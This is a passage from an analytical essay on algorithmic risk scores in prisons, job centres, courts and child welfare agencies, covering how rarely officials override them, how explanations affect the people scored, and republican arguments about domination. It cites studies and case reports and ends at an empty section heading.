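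Staff also changed few of the ratings produced by RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Press reports in 2021, citing the Catalan justice department, put the share at about 3%. infoLibre's *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse* reports that the prisons had applied the tool in more than 89,000 cases by then. Singh and Castillo write that prison staff typically cannot see the scoring rule behind such a tool, so someone who doubts a risk level has to challenge a calculation she cannot inspect. They also found that many prisoners waited longer than the intended six months between assessments. If these delays reflect a shortage of time, staff have another reason to leave a level unchanged.

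*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) discusses both Spanish systems under the heading of automation bias. The agreement rates are equally consistent with automation bias and with conformity.

### When the original score outlives the override

In Catalonia, prosecutors may still use a risk score after prison staff have overridden it. Singh and Castillo cite a March 2026 report in Público by the journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia, which describes several cases in which the prison team lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave reasons. Prosecutors then cited the tool's original score in parole proceedings as grounds for opposing release. The evidence comes from one journalist's investigation, and Singh and Castillo don't say how many cases there were.

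Research on court rulings makes the report more plausible. El Món's *Estos son los motivos del bloqueo sistemático de la fiscalía*, from October 2026, describes a study by Albert González-Jiménez, a criminologist at Pompeu Fabra University. He analysed 2,764 rulings from 2019 to 2024 on prosecutors' appeals against moving prisoners to an open regime and interviewed prosecutors. He concludes that risk tools give prosecutors more room to appeal when a prisoner's risk is medium or high, as if such a rating were incompatible with an open regime. An appeal suspends the move if the conviction was for a serious crime.

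A prison team that wants to move someone with a high score can therefore expect a dispute, and it may decide that a well-reasoned override is not worth writing. This is an inference, because González-Jiménez studied prosecutors and appeals, not what teams do to avoid appeals. A better explanation of the score would do little to solve this problem. The team in Jiménez Arandia's cases already understood the score well enough to reject it, but no rule gave the team's reasons priority over the original score.

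Spanish law requires prisons to consider more than risk. Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, points out that prisons may never hold someone in a stricter regime than the person's progress in treatment justifies. She also notes that the prisoners staff consider most dangerous sometimes finish their sentences without any gradual release, although Catalan research found less reoffending among people who had it. Much of that difference may exist because prisons choose safer people for open regimes. But if gradual release does reduce reoffending, denying it because of a high score could contribute to the reoffending that the score predicted, and the staff who agreed with the score would seem to have been right.

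Critics and officials also disagree about the tool itself. Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, told El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi may overestimate the danger of some prisoners, often from disadvantaged groups, and help keep them in prison. Eticas later tried to reconstruct the tool from outside and called its results partly arbitrary, but Tweakers' *Algoritme dat Catalaanse gevangenen beoordeelt werkt deels willekeurig* questions whether the reconstruction matched the real system. An outside audit that the Catalan government published in 2024 provides firmer evidence. According to Singh and Castillo's summary, the audit found that RisCanvi missed many people who reoffended and had unequal false-alarm rates for Spaniards and foreigners, but these findings don't explain why staff so rarely changed its ratings.

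### Polish job centres and Dutch benefits

Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. The profile determined what kinds of help someone could receive, but counsellors could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, used ministry figures to report that counsellors changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The first two are causes of conformity and the third is closer to automation bias, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

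The override figure is official, but the explanation for it comes from campaigners and researchers. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme, holding that rules about the data belonged in a statute rather than a ministerial regulation. The ruling did not settle whether counsellors had exercised real judgement. The government abandoned profiling the following year.

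In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a risk model to select benefit claims for staff to check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these reviewers had no information about why the model had given a claim a high score. A reviewer who doesn't know what raised suspicion doesn't know what to check, and can easily treat the selection itself as evidence against the family.

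The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authorities in 2021 for unlawfully using applicants' nationality in the model. A parliamentary inquiry had concluded in 2020 that the state's treatment of the families violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised legislators and judges as well as the tax authorities, partly because families had to repay large sums over small errors. An explanation might have shown reviewers that nationality had raised a score, but it would not have changed the repayment rules.

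### Pennsylvania judges who ignored a tool

Most of Pennsylvania's judges never looked at the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. The instrument adds up points for facts such as age, gender, prior convictions and type of offence, giving a total from 0 to 18. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none.

After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission reduced the display to a small box on a form, which does not show judges the total. The box contains the words "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might show that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

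Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Judges may not always know what influences them, but the commission's own figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

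Most of the judges already had a fixed practice of ordering reports for all trial cases, for serious ones or for almost none. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, for example, the reports there contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Many judges knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was on the form, and one did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

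Pruss argues that these organisational causes explain the judges' behaviour better than distrust of algorithms does. About half of the judges worried that risk tools ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But such objections usually came up later in the conversation, and a small majority of the judges supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. One enthusiast preferred a more detailed tool that the county's probation department already used. The order in which people raise objections is weak evidence of how much each one matters, but distrust does not easily explain why judges who supported risk tools still ignored this one.

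Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. The others probably knew even less about the tool, since some cited their ignorance of it as a reason for declining.

Workload can make officials agree with a score, but in Pennsylvania it discouraged judges from following the tool. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to hold someone for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Probation departments would have had to write the extra reports but received no extra resources. Judges saved time by ignoring the box, just as Polish counsellors did by leaving a profile unchanged.

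More than half of the judges wanted different information, and some wanted to know how the tool reached its result. One said, "Show me the math." An explanation might have satisfied their curiosity, but it would have explained a prompt to order reports, and they had already decided whether to order them. The study is poor evidence that judges resist risk scores, since these judges never received one.

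Pruss uses the findings to argue for abolishing such tools, because they consume scarce resources and have shown no significant effect on sentencing. That argument is strong for Pennsylvania's tool but weaker as a general rule, because Kentucky's recommendation did change bail decisions. A tool can affect what judges do when the state attaches it to a decision they have to make.

### Allegheny screeners who had to guess

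Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed the screeners in Allegheny, who used the score in every call they assessed. The screen showed no reasons for a score, so the screeners guessed which facts had produced it. They felt pressure from the organisation to agree with the score, but they also had reasons to disagree. They had heard the caller's account, and they were concerned with whether a child was in immediate danger, while the tool predicted what might happen over a much longer period.

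A screener who wrongly guesses that a large family has inflated a score may discount it when it rests on recent reports of abuse. An explanation could correct her. It could also make an override easier to defend, because she could show her supervisor the entry she thinks is wrong instead of describing a hunch. Conformity and lack of information are separate problems, but an explanation that gives an official a good argument may reduce both.

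Despite the pressure to agree, screeners overrode the "mandatory" label one-third of the time, which shows that requiring approval for an override does not guarantee conformity. This rate covers only the highest scores, so it is not directly comparable with the 3% in Catalonia or the 1% in Poland. Screeners and supervisors already discussed cases together, which may have made it easier to ask for approval. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the tool made decisions more complex and left screeners to correct its biases, so overriding it had become part of their job.

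### Interviews from 2025 and 2026

Yu and Talwalkar separate two questions that studies of reliance often merge. The first is whether an official decides to consult a tool regularly, which they call adoption. The second is how often an official who has adopted the tool replaces her own judgement with the tool's. Pennsylvania's judges mostly did not adopt the tool, so an experiment that shows every participant a score would miss their main response to it.

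The two researchers and their colleagues interviewed 16 people in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector. They identified four influences on whether a person adopts a tool: professional background, opinion of the tool, consequences for that person (such as liability and workload), and consequences for others. Seven participants said that AI decisions were more opaque than human ones and that the lack of explanations made mistakes harder to find.

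One of the study's two participants from law said that defence lawyers used to be able to cross-examine probation officers and other experts about why they thought someone would reoffend. Now the lawyer gets a score and cannot question it. A list of influential inputs would meet only part of this complaint, because the lawyer also wants to press for answers and test the expertise behind the prediction. Some participants in journalism and medicine similarly liked chatbots because they could ask them further questions. The study included too few people from law to show how common this complaint is among lawyers.

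A tool may also fail to help with the part of the job that officials find hard. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help to track routine progress on a case but missed developments that required a social worker's judgement, where staff would have wanted support. Moon and colleagues also cite research showing that accurate predictions often achieve little because agencies have too few good foster homes or housing places. A caseworker with nothing to offer a high-risk family has little reason to study the family's score, even if it is well explained.

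Staff can be quick to adopt a tool that makes their work easier. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in the United Kingdom between June and August 2025. Participants described council staff secretly putting confidential case notes into ChatGPT, despite national guidance against it, and one spoke of more than a thousand users a month at a council. Participants also saw gaps in human accountability for AI. The study did not concern risk scores, but its findings contrast with those from Pennsylvania, where judges ignored a tool that the state had told them to consult.

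### What a low override rate can show

Whether an override rate of 3% shows over-reliance depends on how often the tool is wrong. If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and officials override it in a smaller share *o*, then over-reliance, the share of the tool's errors that officials follow, is at least 1 − *o*/*e*. It equals that minimum if every override corrects an error, and 100% if none does. The table assumes three overrides in 100 cases.

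| Wrong scores, of 100 | Over-reliance if every override corrected an error | Over-reliance if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 = 25% | 100% |
| 30 | 27/30 = 90% | 100% |

With an accurate tool, the same override rate could come from careful or careless officials. RisCanvi resembles the second row. In Singh and Castillo's test, it was wrong about 28.5% of the time when treated as a yes-or-no prediction, so staff who changed 3% of its ratings could have corrected at most about one error in nine. This comparison is rough because the test covered one type of prediction and staff can change ratings for several. It also relies on outcomes that staff could not have known at the time.

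More overrides would not necessarily make assessments more accurate. Singh and Castillo cite research by Portela and colleagues (2025) in which both lay people and experts tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending. In the same research, assessments were most accurate when professionals followed a structured method and could overrule the model. An agency that set a target for overrides could wrongly rate more prisoners as dangerous.

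Recorded overrides can also understate disagreement, because staff may change the inputs instead of the result. Moon and colleagues cite a study of child welfare in which caseworkers manipulated a tool's inputs to get around recommendations they thought were wrong. Staff could do the same with RisCanvi, since prison professionals supply its inputs and 23 of the 43 can change over time, though Singh and Castillo do not report that anyone does. If staff disagreed with ten scores in 100, changed an input in seven of those cases and openly overrode the other three, the agency would record an override rate of 3% even though staff disagreed with 10% of the scores.

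An official who changes an entry to get the score she wants doesn't have to justify an override in writing or discuss it with her supervisor, but she leaves false information in someone's record, and a later official may rely on it. An explanation that lists the most influential inputs could make this easier by showing staff which entry to change. Override statistics would show only more agreement with the scores, so an agency would have to compare the entries with the case files to detect the changes.

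## How explanations affect the people being scored

A prisoner or jobseeker whose file contains a false entry has more reason than any official to look for it. An explanation might help her find it, if the agency gives her one. Most research on the people being scored has examined whether explanations make them trust an agency or feel fairly treated. But a person can feel fairly treated without understanding the decision, and even if she understands it, she may have no way to change it. The line about his pending charge helped Mercedes because his lawyer could read it and challenge it at a hearing.

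### Trust in a police recommendation

The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think a web shop or seller has cheated them. It assesses their report and may advise them not to file it. The tool doesn't predict anyone's behaviour, so the two experiments on it are only indirect evidence about risk scores, but they are among the largest on explanations to citizens.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) built a mock police recommender system and tested it on representative samples in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. In the first experiment, 717 people all received the same recommendation. Some read a procedural explanation (how the tool reached its advice), some a rationale (why it gave this advice in this case) and some both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment, with 1,005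 people, added instructions on how to get the result they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier conference abstract by Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, calls the effect of explanations "major" and the effect of adding instructions "limited but real".

The most concrete figures come from Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*. Among real users whom the tool had advised not to report, 72% reported anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of participants who read a rationale did so. The 63-point gap does not measure the effect of the explanation, because the real users had already seen the tool's older explanations and many probably believed they had lost money, while the participants were dealing with an imaginary purchase.

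The accounts also differ on whether the type of explanation matters. The 2025 article suggests that trust may rise because citizens see the government making an effort, whatever the explanation contains. But the university's page reports a substantial effect for rationales and only a small one for procedural explanations. If the first experiment had four equal groups, including one without an explanation, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations between two types. The finding that explanations raise trust is therefore more secure than the finding that their type doesn't matter.

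If this is true, it is not good for citizens. When the tool wrongly advises against filing a police report, a fraud victim who trusts it does not report the crime. Suppose the tool advises 100 people not to report and is wrong about 20 of them. The table applies the two reporting rates to this example and assumes that victims and non-victims follow the advice equally often.

| | 72% report anyway | 9.4% report anyway |
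|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary reports, from 80 non-victims | 58 | 8 |
| Victims who give up, of 20 | 6 | 18 |

The police save a lot of work, and over-reliance among the victims rises from 28% to 91%. Trusting advice is useful to citizens only if they trust it less when it is bad.

A specific reason could give a victim something to check. According to the university, the rewritten messages may say that the police list the shop as trustworthy, or that the person has not waited long enough to file a report. Someone who ordered a phone three months ago can see that the second reason is false. Because every participant received the same recommendation, the experiment cannot show whether people would notice. A better test would give some participants a reason that did not fit their case and measure whether their trust fell.

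Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis is more cautious about the link between transparency and trust. According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, the thesis argues that transparency also disciplines agencies, which often improve a process once they have to show it to outsiders. This could help people who never read an explanation, but a survey of trust would not measure this benefit.

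### A refused visa and a suspicion of fraud

Explanations also seem to raise trust when the decision is bad news. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, described a refused visa application to some participants and a suspicion of welfare fraud to others. He varied whether the algorithm was open to inspection (accessibility) and whether the agency explained the result. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, but the results were not robust across the two situations.

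People also gave some of the extra trust to the human decision-maker. This trust may be misplaced, because an explanation of an algorithm doesn't show whether the official checked its output. An applicant may think better of an official who approved the output in seconds. Selten and colleagues found no clear effect of explanations on police officers' own trust, so an explanation could reassure the public without changing how officials treat the tool.

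*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China and again found that explanation raised trust. Unlike in the original, accessibility mattered too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The main finding has now held up in two very different political systems. This suggests that it generalizes, but doesn't show that the trust was deserved.

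### Which explanations seem fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, compared four ways of explaining decisions such as a refused loan: feature attribution, counterfactuals, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same groups as the applicant. The style of explanation affected how just people found the decisions mainly when they could compare several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of style. A real applicant normally sees only one, so an agency should not expect a change of style to make much difference.

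Participants also raised objections that no explanation format would resolve. They thought some decisions were arbitrary, disliked judging an individual by other people's behaviour, and found it undignified to be reduced to a number.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the same four styles of explanation with about 160 online participants, using predictions of reoffending from COMPAS data. Some predictions would have changed if the defendant had been of another race. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, reports that counterfactuals and past cases were better at exposing such differences between defendants. Feature attribution and group statistics made people more confident that they understood the model, and they then rated it as fairer. An agency that chose the explanation that made its model seem fairest could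 therefore end up with one that hides unequal treatment.

A lower fairness rating can mean that an explanation has worked. The review describes a 2019 experiment in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a division was uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. An informative explanation should change ratings in this way. In the police experiments, by contrast, researchers counted higher trust as success without varying whether the advice was worth trusting.

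The wider evidence on whether transparency makes algorithms seem fairer is inconsistent. The review cites Wang (2018), in which it did, and Wang and colleagues (2020), in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference. In the 2020 experiment, people also rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if they had read that it was biased against certain groups. Most participants in this research judge a stranger's case or an invented one. Someone facing jail has a much stronger stake in the result, and her view of the explanation may depend heavily on whether the decision goes her way.

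### Explanations compared with a person and an appeal

Agencies can offer people more than an explanation. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) presented 267 people with a loan decision and varied three features: an explanation, human oversight, and a chance to contest the result. They separately measured informational fairness (whether people think they received an adequate account of the decision) and procedural fairness (whether people think the process was fair).

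| Feature | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Raised informational fairness |
| Chance to contest | Raised procedural fairness |
| Human oversight | No detectable effect |

Explanations and appeals served different purposes, so offering one did not make the other redundant. Both kinds of perceived fairness contributed to people's overall judgement.

The result for human oversight is awkward for governments that defend risk scores by saying that an official makes the final decision. But if about half of the participants had each feature, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. Who the human decision-maker is may also matter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used 21 interviews and an experiment with 223 people. It found that the decision-maker's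 profile affected people's views of the decision-maker's ability, good intentions and honesty. The type of model and the source of its data had no such effect.

No one could win an appeal in either experiment. Participants in the loan study reacted to a description of a right to contest, so they might have given the same ratings whether the appeals office was useless or good.

### Confidence without understanding

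Researchers have tested understanding less often than trust. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude and colleagues (2024) interviewed people about two systems, one of which predicted jobseekers' chances of employment. Participants could ask any questions they liked, received spoken answers, and then decided whether they would adopt the system. Their confidence rose after the explanations, but their understanding often lagged behind. Some had trouble judging how much they had understood, and some wanted to leave the understanding to someone else.

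In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave lay people different explanations of a university admissions algorithm, then quizzed them on it rather than relying on their own impressions of how well they understood it. People who could alter an applicant's details and see how the result changed understood the algorithm better, though they took longer. Their trust did not change, and it was unrelated to how much they understood. If that holds more widely, researchers can't infer understanding from a survey of trust, or trust from a test of understanding.

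In Schmude and colleagues' interviews, people who thought a system was risky wanted to know why anyone had decided to deploy it, while those who thought it fairly harmless asked how it worked. Feature attribution explains how a system works, so it may suit the people who are least worried.

### What families and neighbourhoods ask for

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops with 83 people, including families with experience of child welfare agencies, agency staff and service providers. Many were uncomfortable with algorithms in child welfare, largely because they already distrusted the agencies. A parent who believes that investigators treat poor families unfairly has little reason to feel better when she learns which of her records raised the score. However, the workshops suggested that more openness and better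 communication could make people more comfortable.

The workshops set out partly to study comfort, and two of the researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped build Allegheny County's tool. In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) began with the more basic question of whether agencies should use such tools at all. In their seven workshops, 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it worried that predictive tools would continue its existing problems or make them worse. They proposed using data to support families, and also suggested remedies that needed little or no technology.

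The two studies do not show what share of affected families would accept a risk score, because both used small groups of volunteers and the researchers' questions shaped what people discussed. An organiser who asks only how to explain a tool rules out the answer that the agency should drop it.

Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, gave 60 people a tool for mapping predicted crime. The participants were community members, technical experts and law enforcement agents. The agents often accepted the first map they saw, while community members were more willing to change the settings and produce other maps. Community members also questioned the tool's purpose. For example, a resident who thinks the police already patrol her street too much may understand a map perfectly and still object to what the police will do with it.

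*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) proposes explaining why a system was built and deployed, as well as why it produced a particular output. For a child welfare score, the agency might tell families why it chose to predict removal from home and why it used records of public services, which contain more about poor families than rich ones. A family could use these reasons to challenge the policy, but they would be less useful to a parent who urgently needs to correct one false entry.

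In Yurrita, Verma and colleagues' *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people who might face public-sector algorithms asked for help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. Each of these requires a person or an office to do something after the explanation is given.

### Whether people can change the decision

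None of these studies followed real people with wrong scores to find out how many got them corrected. The police experiments came closest, because filing a report despite the tool's advice is a way of contesting it. Explanations made people in those experiments contest the advice less, but the design could not show whether the people who were deterred would have been right to contest it, so it is unclear whether the effect was beneficial or harmful.

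An explanation can help people notice an error in their score, but a correction also requires that they challenge the error and that the challenge succeeds. Suppose 100 people have scores that rest on a false entry. Without an explanation, 20 notice the entry, a quarter of those challenge it and half of the challenges succeed, so two or three people get a correction. If an explanation raises the number who notice to 80 and nothing else changes, ten people get one. If the agency also provides someone to help with the paperwork, and half of those who notice now challenge the entry, 20 people do. If there is no procedure for challenging a score, nobody gets a correction, however clear the explanation is.

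To measure whether explanations help people get errors in their records corrected, researchers could choose at random who receives an explanation, audit the records of everyone in the trial, and count how many false entries each group gets corrected. The audit would have to include people who never complained, since people can't report errors they don't know about. Staff would then have to correct every error the audit found, including those in the files of people who received no explanation.

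## Whether explanations reduce or increase domination

An agency could correct every false entry in its files and still hold power over people that they cannot check. Philosophers in the republican tradition of thought about freedom, which is unrelated to the American party, object to such power even when nobody misuses it. Philosophers who write about algorithms disagree about whether explanations reduce it.

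### Freedom and the kind master

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) present Philip Pettit's republican account of domination with the example of a kind slave master. The master never interferes with his slave but could whenever he liked, so the slave's freedom depends on the master's goodwill. On Pettit's account, someone dominates a person if he can intentionally interfere in her choices and nobody controls how he uses that power. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

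Suppose one judge jails two in every 100 defendants, never gives reasons and faces no appeals. Another jails ten in every 100 under published rules, and a higher court reviews her decisions. The first judge is less likely to jail a defendant, but on Pettit's account that judge dominates him more.

Some philosophers think this emphasis is misplaced. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, measures freedom by the risk of wrongful interference, because he thinks removing the mere possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. He argues that equality between citizens and collective self-government better account for republicans' other concerns.

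According to Sparks and Jayaram, Pettit accepts official discretion if people can contest decisions and punish abuse, if they have good reason to trust the official, if citizens have equal influence over the law, and if the law rests on reasons everyone can accept. Under these conditions, an unwelcome decision is just "tough luck". Explanations matter mainly for contesting decisions and judging the reasons behind the law.

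### Who has power over whom

A judge who can jail a defendant has power over him with or without a risk score. A score also gives the tool's designers power over him, because they influence what the judge believes. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which would affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts. The government that adopts a tool also gains a way to steer many officials at once, as Kentucky did with its recommendation against money bail.

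*Machine learning and power relations* (Maas, 2022) explains how dependence creates this power. If one person needs another to act before she can reach her goal, the other has power over her. In Maas's example, a bank uses a risk-prediction system to decide on loans. Applicants cannot approve their own loans, so they depend on the bank and on the managers and programmers who shaped the system. This dependence becomes domination to the extent that applicants cannot hold those people to account. Maas thinks machine learning makes this likely, because it can be hard to trace a prediction to anyone's decision.

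Maas treats domination as a matter of degree. An applicant who can try another bank is less dominated than one who cannot, and someone who needs a home has more at stake than someone who wants spare cash. By these measures, public risk scores are more worrying than her lending example, because a defendant cannot choose another court and a parent cannot ask a different county to assess her.

Accountability varies more from tool to tool. The points table for the Public Safety Assessment is public, and the New Jersey Supreme Court was able to rule that one entry in Mercedes's assessment was a mistake. The owner of COMPAS chooses to keep it secret. Maas's argument about untraceable decisions applies better to complex models, such as the 95-input model that the European employment counsellors used.

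Maas thinks it is unrealistic to give developers and the public equal power. She proposes outside audits and a role for affected people in designing systems. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), she goes further, arguing that AI systems dominate all citizens of digital societies because basic liberties increasingly depend on systems that nobody can hold to account. But on Pettit's account only an agent can dominate, so the claim is easier to defend if it is about the people behind the systems.

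### Explanations as a check on power

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) starts from cases in which institutions gave people no reasons they could dispute. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for rating teachers and used the ratings to decide whom to fire. The model was complex and belonged to a private company, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain their ratings.

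Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions they cannot avoid, because they need to be able to speak up for themselves. To propose changes or challenge a decision, they need to know the rules and the reasons behind them. To plan, they also need to know what generally causes the outcomes the institution is concerned with. A jobseeker, for example, would need to know which steps help people find work, but a counterfactual explanation might only show which change in her record would lower her score.

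Vredenburgh does not base this right on the republican idea of freedom, but it would limit arbitrary power in the way republicans want. She accepts that information alone is often useless. Kyle Behm took personality tests when he applied for several low-skill service jobs, and he got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh would give people free experts and advocates.

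Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. Citizens must be able to find out whether officials have the right to use their power and are following the proper rules when they use it. Officials don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to explain any decision if asked.

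If a judge relies on secret rules but rightly jails a defendant, the defendant may have no complaint about the result. On Lazar's view, everyone else still has a complaint, because the public cannot control power it cannot inspect. Explanations also need to be backed by possible sanctions. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Binns defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to someone who may then impose a sanction. By that standard, a county is not accountable if it publishes excellent reasons but loses nothing when the public rejects them.

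### How a counterfactual could increase the state's power

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that an explanation can give the state more power over the person who receives it. Her main example is the counterfactual. Supporters of counterfactuals say that they give people a way to reverse bad decisions. For example, someone refused a residence permit might learn that she needs more money in the bank. Pamuk agrees that a correct counterfactual increases a person's power to reach her goal, but she sees a hidden cost:

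1. The person learns what to change but not why the decision was right or whether the procedure was reliable. She cannot examine the advice, so she has to take it on authority.
2. Several different changes might reverse the decision, but the software usually offers only a few. Its designers therefore control which options she sees.
3. If they select what they think is best for her, they are being paternalistic. If they select the smallest change, or any change at random, they may neglect her interests. She cannot tell which they have done.
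4. If the goal is important enough, she has no real choice but to follow the advice.
5. The state can therefore change how she lives, and she cannot tell whether it is acting in her interests.

Pamuk imagines a child protection tool that gives parents counterfactuals, which Allegheny County's tool does not do. A mother who wants her child back might have to stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move house, without learning how any of these changes relates to her child's safety. Pamuk considers this a form of social control, mostly over poor families.

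The real tool's inputs could make the advice even worse, because they include county records on matters such as behavioural health, homelessness and jail. If a mother's contact with public mental health services raised her score, the counterfactual would be a record without that contact. If she took this as advice, she would avoid treatment.

Pamuk's argument is weakest where it moves from power to domination. She defines power over a person as the capacity to change her behaviour, but by that definition even a road sign gives the state some power over drivers. Republican theorists object to power that nobody controls. Whether a counterfactual adds to domination therefore depends on the secrecy in the first three steps, and an agency could remove much of that secrecy. For the Public Safety Assessment, staff could show a defendant the points table and every single change that would have altered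 his score. Pamuk accepts that a complete set of counterfactuals need not be a problem. Her argument is strongest when an agency offers only one or two counterfactuals from a complex model.

She also claims that people who follow the advice make the algorithm more accurate and therefore harder to reform. That seems doubtful. Suppose families who have used a homeless shelter get higher scores because poverty makes removal more likely. A mother who sleeps on a relative's sofa to avoid the shelter lowers her score but remains just as poor. If many parents did this, the tool would become less accurate.

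### Advice from a human caseworker

A caseworker may also tell a mother to stop drinking or move house. Pamuk thinks the algorithm is more troubling because the mother cannot question it or plead her case, and because its advice is less likely to make sense to her. A caseworker who promises to support the child's return after three months of treatment has also made a commitment that a lawyer can quote later.

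*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* likewise rejects the common claim that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems. Lazar adds that nobody needs to read an official's mind to explain her decision, since an institution can record the evidence she used, the procedure she followed and who authorised her.

This comparison assumes a reasonable caseworker. A bad one may keep adding conditions, or describe the mother as uncooperative because she argued. The mother then has to please the caseworker, which is the kind of deference that Pettit's test is meant to detect. She doesn't have to please software, so if the county promised to act on any change that its software recommended, she might be less dominated by the software than by a bad caseworker.

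But a counterfactual doesn't include such a promise. The mother might move house and still have a high score because the county has updated the model. In both cases she needs reasons she can question, a way to appeal, and an assurance that the county will keep its word.

### Transparency and dependence on experts

Another way to explain a tool is to publish its technical details and use methods such as SHAP to show what influenced a score. Pamuk argues that this gives the public more detail than most people can follow and too little help interpreting it. Officials often don't understand the tools either, so both groups depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the tool and can choose what to emphasise. Transparency meant to control the designers may therefore make officials more dependent on them.

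However, people can depend on an expert without being dominated. Mercedes relied on his lawyer to challenge the pending-charge entry, but the lawyer was acting for him. Outside researchers measured how Allegheny's software fault had distorted scores. Vredenburgh's free advocates could meet much of Pamuk's objection if they answered to the people they helped. Simple tools such as the Public Safety Assessment also reduce the need for experts. Pamuk still wants transparency, provided other institutions keep the experts in check.

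### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk instead proposes a system-level justification, in which officials publicly defend the whole system, including its data, its model and the way staff use it. They explain why they chose to predict a particular outcome, how well the tool predicts it, and who gains and loses from it. They must also connect these choices to political values. Allegheny County, for example, would have to defend the cut-off for its "mandatory" label, since lowering it would put more families through needless investigations and raising it might miss more children in danger.

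Lazar would mainly check whether officials had authority and followed proper rules. Pamuk thinks this is too narrow for tools that create new winners and losers. She wants citizens to judge these tools as they would a new budget or a change to welfare benefits, using standards they settle through politics. Officials would answer for them in public hearings, legislatures and the press.

In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were hurt most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep each year's results similar. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant resigned. Pamuk credits the explanations with showing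 the public who was responsible. But students could see their own grades, and many would probably have protested without the explanations.

Allegheny County was unusually open about its screening tool. It published details of the method, paid for outside evaluations and let a researcher observe its staff. Pamuk argues that this still fell short of democratic accountability. Academics reached different conclusions about racial bias, and county officials did not defend the tool's aims and trade-offs in a forum that reached the affected families. The academic findings are partly compatible, as explained earlier, but research cannot determine how many needless investigations are acceptable to find one more child in danger. Pamuk wants officials to defend choices of this kind.

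### Someone with a wrong score today

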